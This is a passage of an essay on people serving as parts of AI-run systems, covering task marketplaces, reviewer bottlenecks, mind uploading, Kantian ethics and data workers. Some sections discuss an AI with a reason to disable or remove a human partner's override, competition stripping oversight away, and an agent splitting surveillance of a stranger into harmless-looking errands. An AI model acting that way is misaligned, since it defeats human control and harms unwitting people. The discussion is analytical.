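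Marshall Brain imagined a purer version in his story *Manna* (2003), in which a program called Manna runs a fast-food restaurant. It speaks to the staff through headsets and breaks each job into tiny steps, such as walking to the store cupboard and picking up a mop. The worker confirms each step before hearing the next. The program can plan a shift using only information, but it would need a body to clean the floor, so the restaurant automates its manager before its cleaner. That order seemed odd when most people expected machines to start with the mopping.

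Davidson and Hadshar (2025) base a forecast on a similar idea in *The Industrial Explosion*. They describe how AI could eventually direct robot factories that build more robot factories, so that physical production grows faster and faster. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, partly because companies have far more data on office tasks than on manual ones. At first, therefore, AI would direct human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them moment by moment. AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate projects across many sites.

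They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The figure combines three gains:

| Source of the gain | Rough size | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
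| More manual workers | 2 times | Large numbers of people leave office work for manual work |

These multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down. They call their work a rough research note, and the estimate has weaknesses. An average worker may fall short of the best because she is less strong or less practised, and spoken instructions would not quickly fix either. Some of the gap between firms comes from better equipment, which they try to allow for by using a less extreme comparison for firms than for workers. The doubling of the manual workforce is close to a guess.

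The reasoning about order is more persuasive than the number. If AI can plan a building site but robots cannot yet lay the pipes, people will lay them under AI's direction. Davidson and Hadshar expect "lots of humans doing physical labour", because human thinking would no longer be useful. They note that achieving the extra output might reduce people's freedom. They also expect this stage to end, because people can work only so fast, even when perfectly directed.

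### RentAHuman

AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026. The jobs include making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users within two weeks and talks of turning people into API endpoints. An API is an interface through which one program calls another, so he is selling a way for software to call on people as it would a subroutine.

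The measured use is much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through an API or a direct connection for AI agents, and the rest through the ordinary website. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications. An Ars Technica reporter describes earning nothing in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

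By 31 May the site had more listings, but few appeared to come from machines. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 task listings, nearly all on RentAHuman. The platforms labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 appeared under only 20 names. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779. One rival marketplace had a single listing and another had none.

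Some agents may be mislabeled as human. In February, all 99 listings from the API and agent channels carried the label "human". But a person can also post through an API, so a listing from that channel doesn't prove that a machine was acting independently. Whether listings are counted by label or by channel, most of the demand for rented humans seems to come from other humans.

The requested tasks fit the argument better than the requesters' identities do. Nearly half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required physical action. The share was 75 per cent for requesters labelled as agents or bots and 45 per cent for those labelled as human, but he treats the difference as unconfirmed because the agent group had only 20 names.

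Some requesters were buying trust. About a quarter of the tasks required workers to use an outside account, such as a social media profile, and 31 per cent required proof of identity. Mehta and Deshkumar found social media jobs with a median price of $1 per worker, one of which offered 500 places. A program can create 500 fake followers itself, but websites try to detect and remove them. Five hundred real people with real accounts are harder to remove. (Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier work on services that solve CAPTCHAs, which charged as little as $1 per thousand. Their customers were paying humans to prove that a program was human.)

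RentAHuman also shows that AI agents need someone else's legal standing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, notes that an AI agent has no legal identity, so when it hires somebody, the contract must belong to its developer, the account owner or the platform. The commentary also cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. If he was right, an AI might one day borrow its legal standing from a company with no people in it, so the need for a human signatory may not be permanent.

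### Are these just jobs?

A sceptic can accept all of these cases and still deny that they involve anything new. Factories have divided work into small steps for centuries, and foremen have told people which step to do. On this view, a worker who labels pictures or delivers parcels for a machine has an ordinary job, and calling her a component makes it sound sinister.

That is fair for many of the cases. The remote assistant who helps a driverless taxi has a shift and a supervisor, decides for herself what guidance to give the car, and can resign. Calling her a "component" describes her place in the process and is not a criticism of the job. An overseer under Article 14 should have even more control, since the law requires that she be able to overrule the machine and switch it off. If she has the time and knowledge to do so, she is using the machine as a tool.

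The comparison with a foreman is weaker when software decides each step. A foreman managing twelve people cannot watch them all, so between his orders they work out for themselves how to do the job. Manna's headset gives workers no chance to do this, and neither would the constant monitoring that Davidson and Hadshar describe. The difference is one of degree, but it determines how much of their own judgement workers use.

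In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. The JURIST commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the worker's claim to be an employee. The person who is most like a machine part might therefore have the best claim to legal protection, though judges in France and Amsterdam have recently ruled against similar drivers.

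The cases group differently when judged by how free people are to leave. Warehouse workers and couriers can resign if they can afford to. Website visitors could avoid reCAPTCHA only by giving up the site they wanted to use, although it took just a few seconds and some users liked helping to preserve old books. People on RentAHuman can ignore any listing, so by this measure they are freer than most employees.

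People hired by an AI agent may know much less about what they are doing than ordinary employees do. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that has to find out a stranger's daily routine. It pays one person to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to report which car is parked outside a house at night. An employee of a detective agency would know that she was following someone and could refuse. These three could also refuse, but each sees only a harmless errand and so has no reason to.

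## The case that machines will drop the human part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they also expect it to have no lasting use for human components. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that almost no problem benefits from human help once a superintelligence is working on it. They ask the reader to imagine being a superintelligence that has to build a power plant, and write that "humans will just slow you down". They add that people already tend to worsen the performance of strong AI systems in chess and medical diagnosis.

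Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would keep people for their usefulness only if people were the best available means to one of its goals. A hand-drawn map is still useful, but few drivers with satellite navigation buy one. Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that optimists start from a future they would like, in which people are still around, and then look for reasons an AI might pursue it too.

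An AI might want human opinions even if they were worse than its own, because a varied group often catches mistakes that a single mind would miss. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design AI minds that differ from each other more than people do and use less energy.

Their reply depends on whether the new minds would make different mistakes. Suppose two AI systems are each right 80 per cent of the time, and a third voter breaks ties. If all three err independently, a person who is right 60 per cent of the time brings the majority's accuracy to 83 per cent, while a third AI as good as the other two would bring it to 90 per cent. But if the third AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the person is the better choice. People would therefore keep some value as advisers as long as AI systems shared blind spots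 that people did not have.

### The slowest step

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies when one of the other parts is a person. Let h be the share of the original time that her step took, and let k be the number of times faster a machine now does everything else. The whole job then runs S times faster, where

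S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, including ten for a person's judgement, so that h = 0.1. A machine that works 100 times faster does the other 90 hours of work in 54 minutes. The job now takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9.2 times faster, and the person accounts for 92 per cent of that time. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make the job more than 10 times faster.

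If the machine could also do her step k times faster, removing her would make the whole job k times faster. The gain from removing her is k/S, which works out at 1 + h(k − 1). For h = 0.1:

| Speed-up of the machine's part (k) | Speed-up of the whole job with her | Speed-up without her | Gain from removing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1.9 times |
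| 100 | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 1,000 times | 100.9 times |

An employer has little reason to get rid of a worker if a machine only doubles the old speed, but if the machine could make the work a thousand times faster, keeping her would mean giving up almost all of that gain.

Something like this ceiling already affects office work. OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval collection roughly 100 times faster than experts. But the GDPval paper puts GPT-5's speed-up at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert has reviewed each output and redone the failures. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the GDPval figures that review time alone would cap the speed-up at 3.6 times, even if the model never made a mistake. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models presumably leave less to redo, but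 they cannot raise that cap unless they also make reviewing quicker.

Amdahl's formula assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to chip design, cautions that real work is rarely so sequential. A person who reviews one draft while the machine writes the next may not delay anything until drafts start to pile up. *Queue & AI* (2026) models such a backlog. Every minute she spends on one draft delays all the others waiting, so careful checking causes more delay as the backlog grows. Her employer may therefore cut the time she spends on each draft well before cutting her job.

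Removing the checker makes sense only when errors are rare enough. In Lijo's worked example, the checker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it, while an error she misses takes up ten hours later. If a fraction q of drafts contain an error, her first minute of checking has roughly a q/5 chance of finding one and saving 590 minutes. That minute therefore saves about 118q minutes on average, which is more than one minute only if q is above about 0.85 per cent. But to be 95 per cent confident that an AI's error rate is below that, somebody would have to check 352 drafts in a row thoroughly and find no errors before removing the checker.

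### Competition without her

Competition could remove people from a process even if nobody calculated whether to keep them. Natural selection occurs whenever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them in different ways and copy whichever ones succeed. In his scenario, overseers check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency", and companies that keep it lose out to competitors.

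Hendrycks also considers the argument from diversity, and accepts that human input may be useful to AIs at first. But he thinks its value will disappear once AIs are better than people at every kind of thinking. A jury may be wiser than one expert, he says, but not if it consists of adults and toddlers. He also cites estimates that computer hardware runs at least a million times faster than neurons. At that speed, an AI of human ability could do the equivalent of 11 days of thinking every second, so it would spend most of its time waiting if it consulted a person.

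The hardware comparison may exaggerate how quickly an AI would think, because one thought might take vastly more operations on a chip than in a brain. But the selection argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, only on whether those who leave people out have a lasting advantage.

Selection could also remove people too soon. In Lijo's example, an AI errs in more than about one draft in twelve, and a checker thinks it errs only a tenth as often as it really does. She saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come to light. If her employer bears that loss, it should eventually fall behind its competitors. If customers or strangers bear it, the employer keeps the 12 minutes and looks more efficient than a careful rival.

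The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) takes the argument to an extreme. He imagines uploads who can buy the use of mental modules, specialised parts taken from other minds. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module, and later rents others to put her thoughts into words and make decisions about her life. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it, and therefore nobody to benefit from the wealth.

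In this scenario, the arithmetic and language modules come from human minds, so machines could keep using parts of people long after the last whole person was gone.

Bostrom does not predict this outcome. He allows that a language module might work well only with an arithmetic module made to fit it, so efficient minds might still be structured somewhat like human ones, but he sees no strong reason to count on that. He also distinguishes two ways to be outcompeted. The losers might die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank. The selection argument supports the second outcome more easily. A shrinking share requires only that systems without people grow faster, whereas extinction also requires those systems to take what people already have.

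### The partner's veto

Even a human partner who responds instantly may be a hindrance to an AI if she can overrule it. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav considers a person whose implant connects her to an AI and lets her override it. If their goals differ, her override can block the AI's goals, which gives the AI a reason to disable the override or get rid of her. niplav calls this a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that helps with almost any final goal, so the AI could take it without any hostility toward her.

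Suppose she would reject one in twenty of the plans the AI ranks highest. Each time, it has to settle for a plan it ranks lower. Getting rid of her becomes worthwhile for the AI when the total value it expects to recover exceeds the effort and risk of trying. Buterin's proposed millisecond interface would reduce the delay she causes but not this incentive, which it could even strengthen by letting her block more plans.

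niplav concludes that merging helps to make an AI safe only if the AI already shares its partner's goals, or is not the kind of system that pursues a goal as far as it can. That is awkward for Musk, who hopes that merging will stop an AI from becoming a rival in the first place.

The incentive to drop the human may be weak in practice. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, assumes an AI that maximises something, but many systems might pursue their goals less single-mindedly or value their human partner's right to stop them. Even a hostile AI might leave its human partner alone while it needed her, or while it expected other people to notice and shut it down. Both reasons would weaken as the AI became more capable.

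### Trying to keep up

Bostrom argued in The Conversation in 2014 that enhancing human brains, which supporters of merging can offer as a remedy for human slowness, would not let people "keep up with the machines". The physical limits on information processing are far higher for a machine than for any brain. He wrote that enhancement would also make machines overtake people sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He still wanted to enhance people first, so that more competent people would manage the change. On his view, then, enhancement helps people prepare for superintelligence but gives them no reason to expect a permanent place inside one.

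niplav makes a similar point about proportions. If an implant makes a supervisor twice as fast or clever, her advantage disappears as soon as the AI doubles its abilities too. In the 100-hour job, doubling her speed would cut her step from ten hours to five and raise the ceiling from 10 times to 20. Her employer would certainly notice the difference, but a machine a thousand times faster than the old method would still spend most of its time waiting.

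The roboticist Michael Milford, replying to Musk in The Conversation in 2017, expected people to be useful in combined systems at first and less so later. He imagined an airport security officer with a brain implant that scans thousands of faces and alerts her to possible threats. A tiny change to an image can make such software mistake a person for a bicycle, but the same change might not fool the officer. He thought there might be less reason to include her as the software improved.

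Milford also considered keeping people to check that a machine's decisions are ethical, which he called the logical role for a human brain in military systems. He doubted this would be easy when the machine draws conclusions from more data than any brain can comprehend. An officer who cannot follow the machine's reasoning can still refuse to act on it, but she will find it hard to judge when to refuse.

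### The years before, and reasons to keep people

Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a machine that is better than people at nearly everything and free to choose its parts. Their argument applies poorly to the period before such a machine exists, when people may be essential for some steps and add nothing to others.

AI development itself is in such a period. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic has described human review of that code as its new bottleneck, much as Amdahl's formula would suggest. It also says in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and that this step is not inevitable. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the scenario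 Anthropic thinks most likely has people keeping control of research on new models. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the quantity of code is a crude measure of progress. Still, they describe a process in which people remain involved but do a shrinking share of the work.

The human share of the work may disappear rather suddenly instead of shrinking smoothly to nothing. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models a job as a long series of decisions and assumes that the AI cannot predict what the person wants in a fixed fraction of them. Better AI reduces the person's effort per decision, but a job twice as large still takes twice the effort. In this model, effort stops growing with the size of the job only when the AI no longer needs the person to specify, check or correct anything. Even a small error rate can keep the person involved, because an AI that gets each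 step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

Liang is least confident in the model's prediction of a sudden change, because an AI that learned during a task might gradually need fewer answers. The model also assumes that the work is for a person. Someone who asks for an app that will earn $100,000 a year may discover only later that she objects to a legally dubious one. The AI has to ask her because it cannot know what she wants, which makes her more a customer than a component. An AI pursuing its own goals would not need to ask, and Liang's model does not cover that case.

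A machine may also have a limited choice of parts. Even if people think too slowly to be useful for cognition, their hands would still be needed as long as robots cannot do the work that Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do under AI direction. And a person who is worse than the machine at everything might still be worth using if the machine's time were scarce enough.

Some people may be kept for reasons other than efficiency. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that institutions cannot stop reviewing AI output and simply blame the software for errors, because people or organisations remain accountable for them. This accountability does more to protect reviewers' jobs than the quality of their reviews. Reviewers can check everything properly only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the hours each one needs, is no more than the hours they have available. AI can multiply the number of outputs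 much faster than an organisation can hire or train reviewers. There is some evidence from patent offices that reviews suffer when time is short. Examiners who get fewer hours per application search less, grant more patents, and grant weaker ones.

Governments could also protect people deliberately. Bostrom suggested taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds of the kind worth preserving. He thought this would work in the long run only under what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, because otherwise countries that refused to pay for such protection would outgrow those that did. Hendrycks likewise sees global coordination as a way to restrain competition. Employers would lose more by complying with such a policy as machines got faster. In the 100-hour example, the job takes about twice as long with the person as without when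 the machine's part runs ten times faster, and about a hundred times as long when it runs a thousand times faster. A fine large enough to deter evasion in the first case may be too small in the second.

The remaining possibility is that the AI might want people around for their own sake, whether or not they helped it think. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unlikely because an AI could want countless other things, and hardly any of them would be best served by a flourishing human civilisation. But developers are trying to make some goals far likelier than others, so the number of possible goals does not settle which ones an AI will have. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how reliably developers can do this. Even if they succeeded, the AI might still drop people from its reasoning, because caring about them would give it a good reason to spare them tiring work that it could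 do faster alone.

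## The ethical case against using people as parts

Even if machine systems still had roles for people, it might be wrong to put anyone in them. Critics give three reasons, each about a different kind of coupling between person and machine. A person who lets hardware take over her brain's functions may not survive the change. A worker inside a machine process may become a mere tool. An overseer may be there mainly to take the blame.

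### Would it still be you?

In *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks readers to imagine a shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells brain enhancements. Customers can buy Human Calculator, which gives them a savant's gift at mathematics, or Zen Garden, which gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. The shop hopes soon to sell Merge, which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Even assuming the products are medically safe, Schneider thinks a customer who bought Merge might cease to exist.

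Her argument starts from what philosophers call essential properties, the ones a thing must have for as long as it exists. If Merge removes one of the customer's essential properties, it doesn't improve her. She ceases to exist, and something else goes home with her memories. Whether Merge is a good buy therefore depends on what she essentially is, and philosophers disagree about that:

| View | What a person essentially is | What Merge would do to her |
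|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | Her body and brain | End her life once it had replaced enough of the brain |
| Soul theory | An immaterial mind | Depends on whether her soul stays with the new hardware |
| Psychological continuity | Her memories, beliefs and personality | Preserve her, unless it changed these too radically |
| No-self view | Nothing, because no lasting self exists | Neither preserve nor end her, since there was no one to survive |

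In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider uses "brain drain" to describe someone killing herself by replacing too much of her brain with microchips. Schneider also worries that microchips might not support consciousness. If they cannot, Merge would turn the customer into what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves as the customer did but experiences nothing.

Many people who want to merge with AI hold a version of the psychological view that Schneider calls patternism. Kurzweil, for example, compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts for years although the molecules change every millisecond. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider tests this idea on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to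 copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android, but after the scan he is still in his original body. The android takes over his legal identity and possessions, and Jake goes to live out his remaining time in a colony on the moon.

The android and the man on the moon both have Jake's pattern, but they are two people, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers adding a second condition, that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the man on the moon meets this condition. But a patternist who accepts it can no longer claim that a person could survive by uploading.

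Jake's case involves copying, but a merger replaces a person gradually and leaves no original behind. The question is whether this is any safer.

### Dave, one per cent at a time

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from an article he published in 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers describes tiny devices that enter the brain, each of which learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it. If every device imitates its neuron perfectly, the person behaves exactly as before and says that nothing has changed.

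Chalmers first asks what happens to the patient's consciousness. It might vanish suddenly, but then a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between rich experience and none. It might instead fade, so that at some stage she could see in black and white while sincerely describing colours. He finds both hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would most probably remain throughout. The fading case is a little less strange than he suggests, since some people with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it. However, those people walk into furniture, which Chalmers's patient would not do.

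He then asks whether she would be the same person. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Write D₀ for Dave at the start and Dₙ for whoever is there after n months. Then:

1. For every n below 100, Dₙ₊₁ is the same person as Dₙ.
2. If a is the same person as b, and b is the same person as c, then a is the same person as c.
3. So D₁₀₀ is the same person as D₀, who is Dave.

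A critic who rejects the first step must say that one month's operation killed Dave. Since the surgeons could replace less of his brain each time, the critic must eventually say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. The critic might instead say that Dave died gradually, but Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in everyone's brain would then raise the same worry.

A brain-based materialist can reply that ordinary turnover always leaves a living brain, whereas Dave's operations end with none. Arguments by small steps are also unreliable, since plucking one hair never makes a man bald, but plucking them all does. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument has this form and puts more weight on continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake and no replacement interrupts his experience, one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, and it is hard to say that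 its owner died along the way. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about a procedure that scans and destroys the brain all at once.

All of this assumes that each new part does exactly what the old one did, but people who buy Merge want to think differently. Chalmers extends his view to them, provided each stage keeps reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But given enough time, the same chain of small steps could lead to a being with none of the customer's memories or values, and even if that counts as survival, it is worth rather little to her.

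The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that, in survival, "what matters cannot be identity". In one thought experiment, surgeons move each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both of the resulting people have his memories, character and plans. If only one half had lived, most people who accept the psychological view would say that he had survived, and the other half's survival can hardly mean that he died. But he cannot be identical to both people, because they are not identical to each other. His relation to each of them therefore contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity.

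Parfit thinks what matters is the continuity of a person's mental life, rather than identity, and this continuity comes in degrees. His view makes Merge somewhat less frightening, since no single neuron separates life from death. It also lets the customer ask a practical question: how much of what she remembers, intends and cares about would carry over? Kurzweil's millionfold expansion of intelligence might preserve little of this, even if every philosopher agreed that it preserved her identity. Parfit's view also has the uncomfortable implication that Jake, on the moon, should find the android's future nearly as good as his own recovery, though in the novel he does not.

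Schneider told Horgan that she still considers herself a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to extend human life and improve human abilities, but that to be safe she would keep to slow, biological enhancements. If she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might take a chance on some chips. That seems sensible, because when the theories conflict this much, replacing a healthy brain risks everything for an improvement, while a dying patient has little to lose.

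The objection doesn't apply to the courier, whose brain stays as it was, and it doesn't obviously apply to an implant that only adds to the brain. But an addition can become a replacement. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would become part of its owner's thinking over months or years. As her brain aged and failed, the exocortex could take over its work until she existed only in the device, without ever having to decide to leave her brain.

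### Albert, Bob and Albob

Schneider's shop also sells Hive Mind, which the Library of Congress (2025) describes as letting customers experience the internal thoughts of people they love. Sotala and Valpola go further and suggest that adding enough connections between two people's brains might merge their minds into one. This would reverse the effect of surgery that cuts the connections between the two halves of a patient's brain, which results in something like two separate minds, each with its own knowledge and attention.

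They give several reasons for merging minds. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a link between their subjects that neither would have thought to look for. Partners in a project could be certain that neither was leaving the work to the other. And a mind that wanted to do several things at once might copy itself and then merge with the copy.

If Albert and Bob become Albob, who remembers both of their lives, some theories of psychological continuity imply that Albob is both of them. Others imply that a person cannot continue as someone who also continues another person, so Albob is a new person and Albert and Bob are gone. Sotala and Valpola therefore ask whether forcing someone into such a union would be murder, and whether Albob would have to honour Albert's contracts.

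Torres expects uploaded people to meld into a single digital hive mind, and regards this as a loss. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) argues that it could be a good way to live. The paper distinguishes rational unity, in which a group shares beliefs, aims and intentions, from phenomenological unity, in which its members share experiences. Both come in degrees. Couples and companies already have some rational unity, and a grandmother who could watch a baby's first steps through the parent's eyes would have some phenomenological unity with the parent. At the extreme, the members dissolve into the group and have no moral standing of their own.

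Danaher and Petersen say people already want much of what a hivemind would provide. Friends and lovers try to get past the barriers between them. Scientific problems now often need large teams, and no single member may understand the whole result. Moralists praise impartiality, which is easier for people who do not see themselves as sharply separate from others. Parfit said that when he stopped believing in a deep, separate self, the walls of his "glass tunnel" disappeared. A hivemind might also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders.

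Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argued against Parfit that people have a practical reason to think of themselves as individuals. Each person has one body and has to decide what to do with it, so they must form a single plan from their various motives. Danaher and Petersen reply that this depends on current technology, and Korsgaard agrees. If two people could control their bodies jointly, the same practical reason might apply to the pair.

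Their treatment of consent is more relevant to human components. To a critic who might compare agreeing to join a hivemind to agreeing to become a slave, they answer that a slave keeps her individuality but loses her freedom, which is part of what makes slavery terrible. They argue that a member who remains an individual should be free to withdraw. A member who loses her individuality completely is closer to a person who chooses euthanasia, which they think people can do rationally. They would have people try milder forms before doing anything irreversible.

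The right to withdraw is useful only while the person who joined still exists as someone who could want to use it, and joining gradually erases that person. A member halfway through the process might feel that the group's wishes are her own, much as Musk hopes an AI's answers would feel like the user's own. Her decision to stay would then be poor evidence that she would have wanted to stay before she joined. One remedy would be to disconnect members at fixed times, before they have merged too far to separate, and ask whether they still want to take part.

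Voluntary joining could also put pressure on people who refuse. Sotala and Valpola observe that minds willing to join may have a large advantage in the labour market. Among uploads, even a slight advantage could become overwhelming. If the best worker in a profession were 0.1 per cent better than the next and did not mind being copied, every employer might choose a copy of that worker. Minds that cared little about staying separate might dominate in the same way. Even though every member would have consented, the outcome could be one that few people would have chosen at the start.

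### Merely as a means

Most human components keep their brains and their individuality, and the objection to using them is older. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) requires each person to treat humanity, in herself or in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This permits using people, as a customer uses a baker to get bread, but forbids treating them only as means. Three things help to distinguish an employee from a mere component: she agreed to the work, she can leave, and she has some say in what it is for.

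Kant's example about consent is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender cannot agree to being used this way, because he does not know about it. The three people in the JURIST commentary are in the same position, because they help an AI agent track a stranger without knowing or agreeing to it. A machine that divides its work into small enough tasks could use people this way without lying to them.

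Kant also wrote that anything with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, while a person has a dignity that allows no equivalent. Planning software that compares a worker with a program on cost and quality sets a price on her work, as any employer does, rather than on her. The process treats her as replaceable as a person only if it gives her no claims beyond the value of her output, for instance if it wears out her wrists because a new worker costs less than a rest break.

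Kant thought a person's consent was not always enough, because the formula also covers how she treats herself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he objected even to selling a tooth to be implanted in someone else's mouth. Few people would now go that far. Still, his view would condemn the customer who bought Merge knowing it would end her existence. Turner and Schneider call that choice "tantamount to suicide", while Danaher and Petersen would let her make it.

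A share in setting ends is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. Wiener would have objected that a headset that dictates every movement leaves no room for it, but many ordinary jobs don't either. A Kantian could reply that those jobs are wrong too, or that they serve the worker's ends, such as feeding her children. The second reply is fair as long as she has enough pay and free time to pursue ends of her own.

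Philosophers in the republican political tradition locate the wrong in domination. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody else could interfere with her choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because her comfort depends on his mood. On this view, a courier whose app can suspend him without explanation is already dominated, even if he has had good jobs all week. A person with an implant may depend on its maker to keep part of her body working. Second Sight, an American company, sold artificial retinas to several hundred blind people and later stopped supporting the devices, leaving the wearers with implants in their eyes that nobody would repair.

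Almost every employee is subject to someone's discretion to some degree, so an objection to all such discretion would condemn almost all employment and wouldn't distinguish human components from other workers. The republican argument also suggests remedies short of a ban. A worker is much less dominated if she can see why the software suspended her, appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, and live for a few months without the job.

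### Fifteen dollars an hour

Data workers, who label examples and rate AI output, provide a test of how well consent works in practice. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Many also spent hours each week waiting unpaid for tasks. The respondents were not a random sample, and the union has an interest in the results because it wants to organise these workers.

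The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). The group documented more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health, including post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. Some of these workers look at killings and sexual abuse all day so that software can learn to recognise them. The interviews show that such harm is serious and that employers could have foreseen it, but not how common it is.

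Defenders of such work point out that people choose it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed this argument in *Exploitation* (1996). If a company may decline to hire someone, and she would rather have a badly paid job than none, it is hard to see how hiring her could be worse than not hiring her. Defenders can add that closing the labelling office would not lift anyone out of poverty.

The strength of this defence depends on whether the job is better than the alternatives, which researchers can test. *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon, 2018) describes an experiment in which five Ethiopian firms offered factory jobs to randomly chosen applicants. The jobs had little effect on income, because they paid less per hour than informal work, and they damaged some workers' health. Most people soon quit. They seem to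 have understood the risks and taken the jobs while they looked for something else.

That result supports part of the defence, since the workers were sensible judges of their own interests. It also shows how important it was that they could leave. Factory work differs from data work, but a moderator who develops nightmares in her second month needs the same freedom. Her original consent is weak evidence that she would choose to continue. Even if the job is the best available to her, a company that could afford counselling and shorter shifts still has a reason to provide them.

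### Somebody to blame

A person can also protect an automated system and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names such people after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a clear but complicated example. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had been looking down, and investigators found that her phone was streaming a television show.

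The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. That system also delayed any hard braking for a second, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

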